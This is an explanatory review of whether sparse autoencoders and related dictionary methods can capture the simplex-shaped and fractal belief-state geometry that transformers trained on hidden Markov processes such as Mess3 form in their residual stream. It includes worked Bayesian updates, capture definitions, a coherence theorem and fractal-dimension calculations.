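# Can sparse dictionary methods capture fractal or continuous belief geometry in neural network activations?

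## Beliefs, activations and sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary methods describe each internal state of a neural network, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, the dictionary. The most common is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers use to look for meaningful units inside language models. Belief geometry comes from a different line of research. A network trained to predict sequences can maintain a probability distribution over the hidden causes of its input, updating it as it reads. When these distributions are plotted as points, they form definite shapes in the network's activations, and some of the shapes are fractals. It is an open question whether a dictionary of separate directions can describe such a shape in a usable way or whether it splits the shape into unrecognisable pieces.

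### Prediction and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The small experiments on belief geometry train models in the same way, but the vocabulary may have only two or three tokens, and the "text" comes from a random process defined by the experimenters.

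Nearly all of these models are transformers, stacks of layers that work on a shared set of vectors. As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes, the model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then applies a linear map to the vectors, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to them. The sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far is called the residual stream. After the last layer, another linear map turns this sum into scores for the next token. The residual stream at one token position, after a given layer, is an activation vector. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

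The individual coordinates of this vector have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. To find out what an activation vector encodes, we therefore have to search for directions, or larger structures, that need not line up with the coordinates.

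### Hidden states and belief states

Hidden Markov models give the clearest answers to what a good predictor would have to store in that vector. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unobserved states and emits a visible token at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three states in a cycle. The process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again.

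An observer who knows this rule but joins midway must work out which part of it produced each token. A single 1 could be the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the first is twice as likely. Three tokens are always enough to tell. Until then, the observer's knowledge is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process, given the tokens seen so far.

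An observer uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each token. In an example with invented numbers, a process has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.2 in state A and 0.8 in state B, and otherwise emits a 0. After each token, it switches state with probability 0.1. The observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees a 1.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that state producing the token, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for B. Dividing both by their total, 0.50, gives 0.2 and 0.8. But the process may have switched states since, so the new belief in A is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the belief in B is 0.74. The observer now expects another 1 with probability 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.644, up from 0.5.

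Shai and colleagues write the two steps as one. For each token x there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If η is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, the next belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator is simply the probability of seeing x at all. In the example, T(1) has the rows (0.18, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.72). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by it gives (0.13, 0.37), and dividing by the sum gives 0.26 and 0.74 again.

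The two processes differ in how many beliefs the observer can pass through, which will matter for dictionaries. In the cycle, the observer soon becomes certain, after passing through only a handful of beliefs. In the two-state process, the observer never becomes certain, because a switch is always possible. During a run of 1s, the belief in B rises towards about 0.87 but never reaches it. Each further 1 moves the belief a little closer to that limit, so there are infinitely many beliefs to pass through.

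A network trained to predict the next token has to track more than the next-token probabilities. In the cycle, an observer who has seen nothing, one who has seen 1 then 0, and one who has seen 0 then 1 all give even odds for the next token, but they hold three different beliefs and will make different predictions one step later. This reasoning comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics about the limits of prediction. Paul Riechers, who works in the field and co-authored the 2024 paper, explained to Filan in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* that two pasts count as the same only if they imply the same probabilities for the entire future.

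Hidden Markov models are also less restrictive than they look. Shai and colleagues note that such a model can produce any data set of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states and rules that change over time. For something like natural language, though, the space of beliefs would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold it only in a compressed form, and nobody yet knows what that form is.

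### The simplex

A belief over n states is a list of n nonnegative numbers that add up to one. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and every other point represents some uncertainty.

The numbers in the list are also barycentric coordinates, the weights that place a point among the corners. The belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) sits at 0.6 times the first corner plus 0.3 times the second plus 0.1 times the third. In an equilateral triangle of height one, the same three numbers are the point's distances from the three sides. These numbers are also enough for optimal prediction. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) explains this for a three-state process, where the best forecast is an average of the forecasts for each state, weighted by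 the belief. The belief states that a process can produce make up its belief set, which usually fills only part of the simplex.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes of this kind and found that a linear map plus a constant recovers the belief state from the activations. For a three-state process called Mess3, the recovered points form a fractal inside the triangle, closely matching the one the update rule predicts.

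Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, says it is an open question whether models trained on ordinary text do anything similar, though barycentric coordinates would be a natural code for a network that tracks hidden states. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, comes closest to a controlled test. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text while nudging it, token by token, along one of eight directions chosen by a hidden Markov chain. A small transformer trained from scratch on that text learned to represent a belief about the hidden variable. A linear map from its best layer accounted for about half of the variance in the exact belief (R² = 0.49).

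The signal is real but imprecise. A control model, trained on text where the hidden variable jumped between the eight states in no particular order, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Much of the score therefore comes from information about the current state, and fairly little from information about how the states follow one another.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activation vectors through a bottleneck. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes

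f = σ(Ex + b)

where E is a matrix, b a vector of constants, and σ a nonlinear function that sets many of the results to zero. The entries of f are the activation values of the latents, the SAE's units, and none of them is negative. There are many more latents than x has dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million of them on GPT-4. The decoder then adds up one fixed vector for each active latent, its decoder direction:

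x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation x and its copy x̂. S(f) is the sparsity penalty, which grows as the SAE uses more latents or uses them more strongly, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction loss. The two terms conflict because, with a dictionary of fixed size, using fewer latents generally makes the copy worse.

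Three kinds of SAE are in common use, and they differ in σ and S:

- An L1 SAE sets negative values to zero (a function called ReLU) and penalises the sum of the activation values.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, which makes a penalty unnecessary. The idea goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes values below it, leaves values above it alone, and penalises the number of active latents.

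Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.0 for four latents before applying σ. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with k = 2 keeps only 3.0 and 1.2, as does JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5. The L1 penalty is known to shrink latents that should be strongly active, because it grows with the size of each value as well as with the number of nonzero values. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason for preferring TopK.

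### Why the dictionary consists of directions

Sparse dictionary methods are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks mostly represent features of their input linearly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. In a classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

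A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network fits more features by using directions that are almost at right angles. This causes some interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others, but the interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were nearly always present, but stored more than two when the features were rare.

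An SAE is meant to undo this packing. Simplex, the research organisation Shai and Riechers founded, describes the underlying picture as an imaginary larger network, with one neuron per feature, that the real network has compressed into a smaller space. The SAE's latents are supposed to be the larger network's neurons. Early evidence suggested that this could work. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that they had built artificial data from known features and recovered those features almost exactly with an L1 SAE. Their first results on a real language model were inconclusive. The test on artificial data was also very unlikely to fail, because the data consisted of sparse sums of separate features, which is the structure the method is designed to find.

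The hypothesis is also somewhat imprecise. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, and Shai and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition of the word.

### Where beliefs and dictionaries conflict

Beliefs seem well suited to an SAE. A linear map recovers them from the activations, and each point in the triangle is a weighted sum of three fixed vectors with no negative weights. An SAE could express that with three latents, one per hidden state, whose activation values are the barycentric coordinates. Two would be enough if the constant vector c were at one of the corners. For a two-state process, a single latent would be enough. Levinson excludes two-cornered shapes from the search for belief geometry because a segment is no different from an ordinary linear feature, so the interesting cases start at three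 states.

The sparsity penalty favours latents that are inactive most of the time. This suits features in superposition, which are usually absent, but not beliefs, which are always present. In the two-state example, neither probability falls below about 0.13. In a three-state process where any state can emit any token and move to any other, all three probabilities stay above zero, so all three latents would have to be active at every token.

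A dictionary with enough latents can use a sparser option called tiling, which gives each region of the triangle its own latent. Only one latent is then active instead of three, but this introduces some error, which shrinks as the regions get smaller. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case in a footnote, where an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would have no interesting structure. Good reconstruction and sparsity therefore don't establish that a dictionary has found the triangle.

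The choice between spanning and tiling matters more when the belief set is a fractal. Three latents that span the triangle reproduce every point in it, whether the belief set is a fractal or a smooth blob. A tiling with a finite number of regions always leaves out some of a fractal's detail, because a fractal has detail at every scale.

The same difficulty arises well beyond toy processes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along curved surfaces or loops in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. They don't conclude that SAEs are useless for representing these concepts. If an SAE reconstructs the activations well, the geometry must still be present somewhere in its latents, but it is not yet known whether it is there in a usable form.

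Their results may not carry over directly to beliefs because, as Jerpelea points out, an arrangement of concept values and a belief are different objects. The loop of weekdays is an arrangement of the seven values a concept can take, while a belief about the weekday is a probability distribution over those values, a point in a simplex with seven corners.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose a looser version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points taken from several curved sets. The original hypothesis is the special case where every set is a single ray. For beliefs, at least, there is decent evidence that activations are sums of this kind. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent hidden processes running at once. A single joint belief about all five would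 vary in 242 dimensions. The transformers ended up using about ten, two for each process, with the processes in orthogonal subspaces. The activation is therefore a sum of independent parts, consistent with the hypothesis, but each part is a two-dimensional shape that a single direction cannot represent.

### The order of work

Testing whether a dictionary captures a belief set takes several steps, most of which depend on the one before. The first is to define capture, because low reconstruction error is not an adequate definition. The next is to compute the true belief set and its fractal dimension from the process, which doesn't require a network. A linear probe can then confirm that the trained network represents that set. Without this check, one could mistake a fault in the network for a fault in the dictionary. It also helps to know how well one can estimate a set's dimension from activations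 alone, because outside toy processes no other evidence is available.

Once the shape is known, one can predict how a sparsity penalty should affect it, then train SAEs on known shapes and score them against the prediction. Where single directions fall short, the obvious alternatives are dictionaries of subspaces or regions. Language models come later because nobody knows their true belief sets, which would be needed for comparison. When a dictionary fails on a toy or a language model, researchers still have to determine whether the cause lies in the data, the network, the dictionary's design or its training.

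## Deciding what counts as capturing a belief set

"Capture" can mean at least five things when applied to a dictionary and a belief set:

1. Low error: the SAE's copies of the activations lie close to the originals.
2. Compact capture: one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the set.
3. Meaningful latents: each latent corresponds to something a person could name, such as one hidden state.
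4. Readable position: the activation values of a known group of latents are enough to work out where in the set a belief lies.
5. Fine structure: the copy keeps the set's gaps and clusters down to some small, stated scale.

A dictionary can meet any of the first four criteria and still fail the next one on the list. The five are easy to confuse because a dictionary that did everything right would meet them all.

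### How the standards come apart

A dictionary can reconstruct a curve with low error, and make position along it easy to read, without capturing it compactly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires a running count of the characters in the current line. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. The dictionary, from a close relative of the SAE, covers this curve with ten latents. Each is active over its own range of counts (35 to 55, for example), and only two or three are active at a time. Their sum follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. This is tiling, but the position is easy to read from the active latents.

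Compact capture doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. The Mess3 belief set stays clear of the triangle's corners, so many other triangles in the same plane also enclose it, and three latents pointing at the corners of any of them can reproduce every belief equally well. With these other triangles, each activation value is a blend of all three hidden-state probabilities. The correct triangle also depends on the choice of model. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate the same process, so anyone looking for one latent per hidden state has to specify which model they mean. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to use the states of a minimal one.

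Latents can also be meaningful without making the position readable. Suppose there are three latents, each active only when its own hidden state has a probability above 0.8. Each latent has a clear meaning, but all three are zero for both (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), so they can't distinguish those beliefs. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a real case from Llama 3.1 8B, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the two latents sit at opposite ends of one temperature curve.

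Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that even if an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly and every latent had an accurate description, the descriptions wouldn't explain why the decoder directions lie where they do. For example, a reader couldn't tell from seven correct weekday labels that the days form a circle in the right order. However, a triangle in the decoder directions is only weak evidence of a belief, because it may be what Levinson calls a "tiling artifact", a group of latents that spans a simplex-shaped region although the barycentric coordinates inside it predict no more than a single latent does.

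A readable position may still be too blurred to show fine structure. Gurnee and colleagues' probes for the character count had a typical error of about five characters, which is accurate enough to place a token in the line but not to separate neighbouring counts. The problem is worse for a fractal such as the Cantor set, which is what remains of a segment of length one after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Suppose a group of latents locates each point with a random error of up to 0.02 in either direction. If the points are spread evenly over the set, their variance is 0.125 and the error variance is about 0.00013, so R² is about 0.999. But errors of that size can fill every gap narrower than 0.04, and only three gaps are wider, so the copy loses nearly everything that makes the set a fractal despite the high R².

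### The flat-plane argument

There is a good argument that fractals pose no special difficulty for a dictionary. The Mess3 fractal that Shai and colleagues recovered lies in a two-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional residual stream, and a few directions are enough to span that plane. The coefficients that occur determine whether the points form a fractal or a disc, so the directions need no special property, just as the same pair of axes can plot either shape. A linear code that is invertible on the plane also preserves the fractal's detail, including its dimension, because it changes distances only by bounded factors.

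The argument is correct about what a dictionary can do, but it doesn't establish that training will find those few directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle in a plane. The SAEs could reduce their total loss by tiling the circle with more latents, each active more rarely. The circle lies in a plane and has no fractal detail, so neither flatness nor smoothness prevents tiling. The gain was small, though, and one toy result doesn't show how strongly training favours tiling elsewhere.

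The flat-plane argument also fits a broader view of what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A curve or surface can meet both conditions. Each of its points defines a ray from zero, where the angle gives the meaning and the distance along the ray gives the intensity. On this account, a whole belief set could be one multidimensional feature.

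Beliefs fit the account a little awkwardly, because their probabilities always add up to one and a belief has no separate intensity. If zero is at the centre of the triangle, moving outwards along a ray makes the observer more confident, which changes the belief itself.

Olah's account also helps explain why training might not find the few directions we would choose. No ray of a multidimensional feature is privileged, so infinitely many directions are candidates for the dictionary. Olah leaves open whether a given shape has a natural set of one-dimensional features for describing it. For a belief simplex, the corners are the obvious choice, but neither the reconstruction loss nor the sparsity penalty is defined in terms of them. Olah also gives a warning that applies to fine structure. Even when the first few principal components give a clean picture, the rest may be essential to the geometry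 rather than noise.

### Span dimension and intrinsic dimension

The belief set of Mess3 spans only a few directions because the process has three states. With more states, a belief set's span dimension and intrinsic dimension can differ. The span dimension is the number of linear directions needed to contain the set, after allowing for a constant offset. The intrinsic dimension describes how fast the number of points within a small radius grows with the radius. For a smooth set, it is the number of independent ways to move within it.

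An observer of 50 hidden states arranged in a ring might always hold a belief shaped like a bump of fixed width, centred somewhere on the ring. The bump's centre determines the belief, so the set of possible beliefs is a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of one. But each state's probability rises and falls at a different place along the curve, so the curve can bend through all 49 dimensions of the simplex. If the bump's width also varied slightly, the set would be nearly one-dimensional and would still span just as many dimensions.

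*Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* (Roy, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) simulated a robot in a maze of two circular corridors with 200 possible positions. The robot's beliefs had three degrees of freedom: where along the corridor it probably was, how certain that was, and how likely it was to be in one corridor rather than the other. The paper applied principal components analysis (PCA) to 500 of these beliefs. PCA finds the best-fitting flat subspace of a given dimension. The error stayed fairly high until PCA had 10 to 15 directions, and some reconstructed probabilities were negative. A nonlinear variant, which takes the exponential of a weighted sum of directions, needed only four directions.

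An SAE's decoder is linear, so compact capture depends on the span dimension. Bhalla and colleagues also distinguish this from the intrinsic dimension. One angle describes a position on a circle, but spanning the circle takes two directions. They link the intrinsic dimension to tiling, where it affects how many local detectors a set needs. Compact capture and tiling can overlap. In the ring, a dictionary with one latent per state is compact relative to the 49-dimensional span, but if the bump is narrow, each latent is strongly active only on a short stretch of the curve, as in tiling.

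A linear probe can find a direction that predicts a quantity well even when that direction doesn't contain the whole representation. In Haiku, for example, a probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the representation is a curve through about six dimensions.

### A definition and a recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues turn compact capture into a formal definition, which they call subspace capture. An SAE captures a set M with precision ε if it has a fixed group S of at most k latents such that, for every point x in M,

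‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the latents in S, fᵢ(x) is a latent's activation value, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Here k is the span dimension of M, and x is measured from the SAE's constant vector. The group has to be the same for every point. The precision also sets a scale for fine structure, since two points more than 2ε apart must have different reconstructions.

They then prove a theorem about when this kind of capture is possible. It depends on the dictionary's coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its decoder directions. Suppose that M lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace, that k of the decoder directions span exactly that subspace, and that

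μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If the SAE reconstructs M with error at most λ, an idealised sparse decoder using the same dictionary captures M to a precision proportional to λ.

The proof compares the sparse code for a point with a second code that uses only the k spanning directions and may have negative coefficients. Both codes produce nearly the same vector, so their difference produces a vector close to zero. When coherence is low and the codes are sparse, this can happen only if they differ little outside the k directions. The second code has no weight there, so the sparse code has little, and dropping that weight reduces accuracy only slightly.

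The idealised decoder is a search procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time to reduce the remaining error. A trained SAE computes its code in a single pass and may select different directions. It could reach low error without using the group, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions has many codes for the same point.

### Testing the condition on a triangle

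A three-state simplex, the simplest interesting case, fails the condition, as a short calculation that is not from the paper shows. The centre of the triangle is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it from the first two corners gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). Their dot product is −1/3 and each has a squared length of 2/3, so the cosine between them is −1/2, as it is for the other pairs. The coherence is therefore at least 1/2, which is above the limit of 1/3 for k = 2.

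Three lines through a point in a plane always include two that are at most 60 degrees apart, so any three directions in a plane have a coherence of at least 0.5. The condition therefore rules out a third decoder direction in the plane. Ten directions tiling the plane would have a coherence of at least 0.95. Because the theorem applies only to dictionaries that have no spare directions to tile the plane, it can't be used to predict whether training will produce tiling.

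The limit also tightens quickly as the span grows. For the ring of 50 states, k is 49 and the coherence has to be below 1/97, or about 0.010. The smaller SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama have 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that at least one pair of directions in any dictionary of that size has an absolute cosine of 0.0146 or more, so the theorem can't apply to such a dictionary if k is above 34. Capture may still be possible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

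### Why a plane needs three non-negative directions

The three corner directions can reconstruct the whole triangle. Two directions span the plane, but an SAE's activation values are never negative, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions. If the constant vector is at the centre of the triangle, some beliefs lie outside any such wedge. The third corner direction points into the uncovered part, so the three latents together can reach every point around the centre.

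The vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ run from the centre to the corners. The belief (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) lies at 0.6v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.1v₃ from the centre. The three vectors add up to zero, so subtracting 0.1 from every coefficient gives the same point, 0.5v₁ + 0.2v₂. Most beliefs need two of the three latents, and which two depends on the region. By the same reasoning, a simplex with n corners spans only n − 1 dimensions but needs n directions around its centre if the coefficients must be non-negative.

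When the constant vector is at a corner, two latents are enough, but even these don't meet the theorem's condition if the triangle is equilateral. Their directions are 60 degrees apart, so the coherence is again 0.5. If the network represents the triangle with a right angle at that corner, the directions are orthogonal and the theorem can apply. But nothing in ordinary SAE training ties the constant vector to a corner. Codes that allow negative values, as in some block dictionaries, avoid the problem.

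For a belief set that surrounds the centre, the formal limit of k latents is therefore one too few for an ordinary SAE. A fair test of compact capture should allow n latents for n states, and it shouldn't require them all to be active at once. Bhalla and colleagues describe capture as the same latents firing on every input. The code 0.5v₁ + 0.2v₂ uses only two of its dictionary's three latents, so it would fail that test even though the dictionary reconstructs every belief in the triangle exactly.

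## Computing the true belief set and its fractal dimension

The process alone determines the belief set. For each token x, the update rule η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**) defines a map f_x from the simplex of beliefs to itself. Reading a sequence means applying these maps in order, one per token.

A collection of such maps is called an iterated function system. If the maps bring points closer together, applying them repeatedly leads to the same set from any starting point, and that set is often a fractal. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, showed that belief updating is a system of this kind. Each step applies one map at random, and the probability of applying f_x is the denominator of the update rule, which depends on the current belief.

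### Halfway to a corner

In the simplest case there are three tokens, and each one moves the belief halfway towards its own corner of the triangle. Starting from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), token A moves the belief to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and token B then moves it to (1/3, 7/12, 1/12).

The map for A shrinks the whole triangle to a half-size copy in A's corner, and the other two maps do the same for the other corners. The three copies leave a hole in the middle. Applying the maps again puts a hole in the middle of each copy, and so on forever. The result is the Sierpinski triangle. A line segment consists of 2 = 2¹ half-size copies of itself and a square consists of 4 = 2², where the exponent is the dimension. The Sierpinski triangle consists of three half-size copies of itself, so its dimension d satisfies 2^d = 3, which gives d = log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.585.

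This example involves no inference. After a long sequence, the position is a weighted sum of corners, with weight 1/2 on the latest token's corner, 1/4 on the one before, then 1/8, and so on. Any fading memory of recent tokens has this form, and it can produce a fractal if it fades fast enough. If each token leaves a fraction r of the old position, the three smaller copies of the triangle are separate for r below 1/2, and the dimension is log 3 / log(1/r), or about 1.2 for r = 0.4. For r of 2/3 or more, the copies cover the entire triangle and there is no fractal.

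A fractal in a network's activations is weak evidence of beliefs unless it matches the one the update rule predicts. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports two different fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. One appears in the final output. The other appears between the attention step, which collects information from earlier positions, and the rest of the layer. Attention produces this second fractal by adding three vectors, with weights that hardly depend on which tokens came before.

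A belief set can also be fractal but useless for prediction. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) gives a three-state hidden Markov model whose belief set is exactly the Sierpinski triangle. Each of its three tokens has probability 1/3 whatever the belief, so an observer could ignore the beliefs and predict just as well. The paper also discusses a two-state model with the same defect, whose belief set is a Cantor set and whose output is a series of fair coin flips. Training a network on either model's output would not reward it for representing the fractal, so failure to find the fractal would not be a fault in the dictionary.

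### Why there is exactly one limit set

In 1981 the mathematician John Hutchinson proved that a finite collection of contracting maps has exactly one limit set. Start with any closed, nonempty set of points S, apply every map to it, and join the results into a new set. If every map shrinks distances by at least some fixed factor, then two different starting sets get closer by at least that factor in each round, so they all converge to the same limit. For three tokens, the limit is the only such set that satisfies

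S = f_A(S) ∪ f_B(S) ∪ f_C(S).

The probabilities don't appear in this equation. As long as none of them is zero, they affect only how often the belief visits each part of the set, not which points belong to it. This distinction matters a great deal for Mess3's dimension.

Belief updates don't always shrink ordinary distances. In Mess3, one A from a uniform start gives a belief in A of 0.85, and two As give 0.975. If a B comes next, the two beliefs become 0.355 and 0.540, which are further apart.

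Jurgens and Crutchfield avoid this problem by measuring distance in log odds. The projective distance between two beliefs is the largest difference, over all pairs of states, between the log odds they assign to the pair. Seeing a token shifts both observers' log odds by the same amount, so the distance doesn't change. The chance that the hidden state has switched then brings the two beliefs closer together. In the example, the projective distance falls from 1.92 to 0.76. A formula that Garrett Birkhoff found in the 1950s bounds the factor by which the distance shrinks. For Mess3 the bound is 17/19, so every token removes at least a tenth of the projective distance between any two beliefs.

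### Mess3, one token at a time

Mess3 has three hidden states and three tokens, all named A, B and C. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x = 0.05 and stays put with probability 0.9. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.075. The entries of T(x) are products of these numbers. The matrix for token A is

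| From state | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| B | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| C | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

For instance, the top left entry is 0.9 × 0.85. Relabelling the states gives the matrices for B and C. Shai and colleagues used these values.

Updating the belief by hand is easier in two steps. The first step accounts for the move by replacing each probability p with 0.05 + 0.85p. (This 0.85 is 1 − 3 × 0.05, and it equals the emission accuracy only by coincidence.) The second step multiplies the result by 0.85 for the state that matches the token and by 0.075 for each of the others, then divides each product by their total.

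The move leaves the uniform belief unchanged, so a first token of A gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the second token is also an A, the move turns the belief into (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375), multiplying gives (0.6566, 0.0085, 0.0085), and dividing by the total of 0.6737 gives about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). If the second token is a B instead, the products are (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), and dividing by their total of 0.1632 gives about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

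The totals are the token probabilities. After one A, the next token has a 67% chance of being A and a 16% chance of being B. In general, the next token is x with probability 0.114 + 0.659η_x, where η_x is the current belief in the state matching x. Different beliefs in Mess3 therefore always give different predictions, which is not true of the Sierpinski model.

A long run of As moves the belief towards (0.989, 0.005, 0.005), and every probability in the limit set lies between 0.005 and 0.989.

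### Token strings as nested triangles

The update map sends straight lines to straight lines, so it sends triangles to triangles. After an observer sees an A, their belief lies in the triangle with corners (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593), whatever they believed before. These corners are the beliefs that result from seeing an A when certain of state A, B or C, respectively. Tokens B and C have triangles of the same shape around their own corners of the simplex.

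The A triangle contains three smaller ones, for the strings AA, BA and CA. Each of these contains three more, one for each possible preceding token. There are 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 triangles at depths one to five. Two contexts that end in the same five tokens lie in the same depth-five triangle, whatever tokens came earlier.

This makes the set simple to compute. Enumerating every string is practical for short contexts. Shai and colleagues' transformers take at most ten tokens as input, so a Mess3 model can receive 88,572 different strings, and computing the belief for each takes a few multiplications. Alternatively, one can generate one long sequence and record the belief after every token. Jurgens and Crutchfield plotted 100,000 beliefs for each process this way, after discarding the first 50,000 to remove the influence of the starting point.

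The two methods produce the same shape but weight it very differently. The table groups the 27 three-token strings by pattern, so "AAB" means any token twice and then a different one. Its values were calculated for this reference using the matrices above, starting from the uniform belief. The last two columns give values for a single string of each pattern.

| Pattern | Number of strings | Belief after the string | How often it occurs | Share of the full triangle's area |
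|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 3 | (0.988, 0.006, 0.006) | 17% | 0.01% |
| AAB | 6 | (0.540, 0.423, 0.037) | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| ABA | 6 | (0.860, 0.119, 0.020) | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| ABB | 6 | (0.052, 0.934, 0.014) | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| ABC | 6 | (0.178, 0.280, 0.542) | 0.8% | 9.8% |

Half of all three-token stretches repeat a single token, and the resulting beliefs cluster in three tiny regions near the corners. The six ABC triangles take up more than half the area, but the process visits them less than 5% of the time. A plot with one dot per string shows an intricate figure spread across the triangle, but the beliefs a network has to represent during training are mostly near the corners, and so are the activations that an SAE would train on.

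### Dimension from entropy and contraction

The Sierpinski calculation works only if every copy shrinks by the same factor. In Mess3 the factor depends on the token and on the current belief, so Jurgens and Crutchfield use averages instead.

One average is the entropy rate, h, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given all past tokens. For three equally likely tokens, h is ln 3, or about 1.10. The others are the Lyapunov exponents, the average logarithms of the factors by which a token stretches or shrinks the gap between nearby beliefs. A belief triangle has two exponents, both negative, with λ₁ for the direction that shrinks more slowly and λ₂ for the other.

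In one dimension the argument takes a few lines. After n tokens there are roughly e^(hn) typical strings, and each one confines the belief to a patch of size about e^(−|λ₁|n). The dimension is the logarithm of the number of patches divided by the logarithm of how small they are, so it is h / |λ₁|. In a triangle there are three cases:

- If h is less than |λ₁|, the dimension is h / |λ₁|.
- If h lies between |λ₁| and |λ₁| + |λ₂|, the dimension is 1 + (h − |λ₁|) / |λ₂|.
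- If h is larger still, the dimension is 2.

For the Sierpinski triangle with equally likely tokens, h is log 3 and both exponents are −log 2. The middle case gives 1 + (log 3 − log 2) / log 2 = 1.585, as before.

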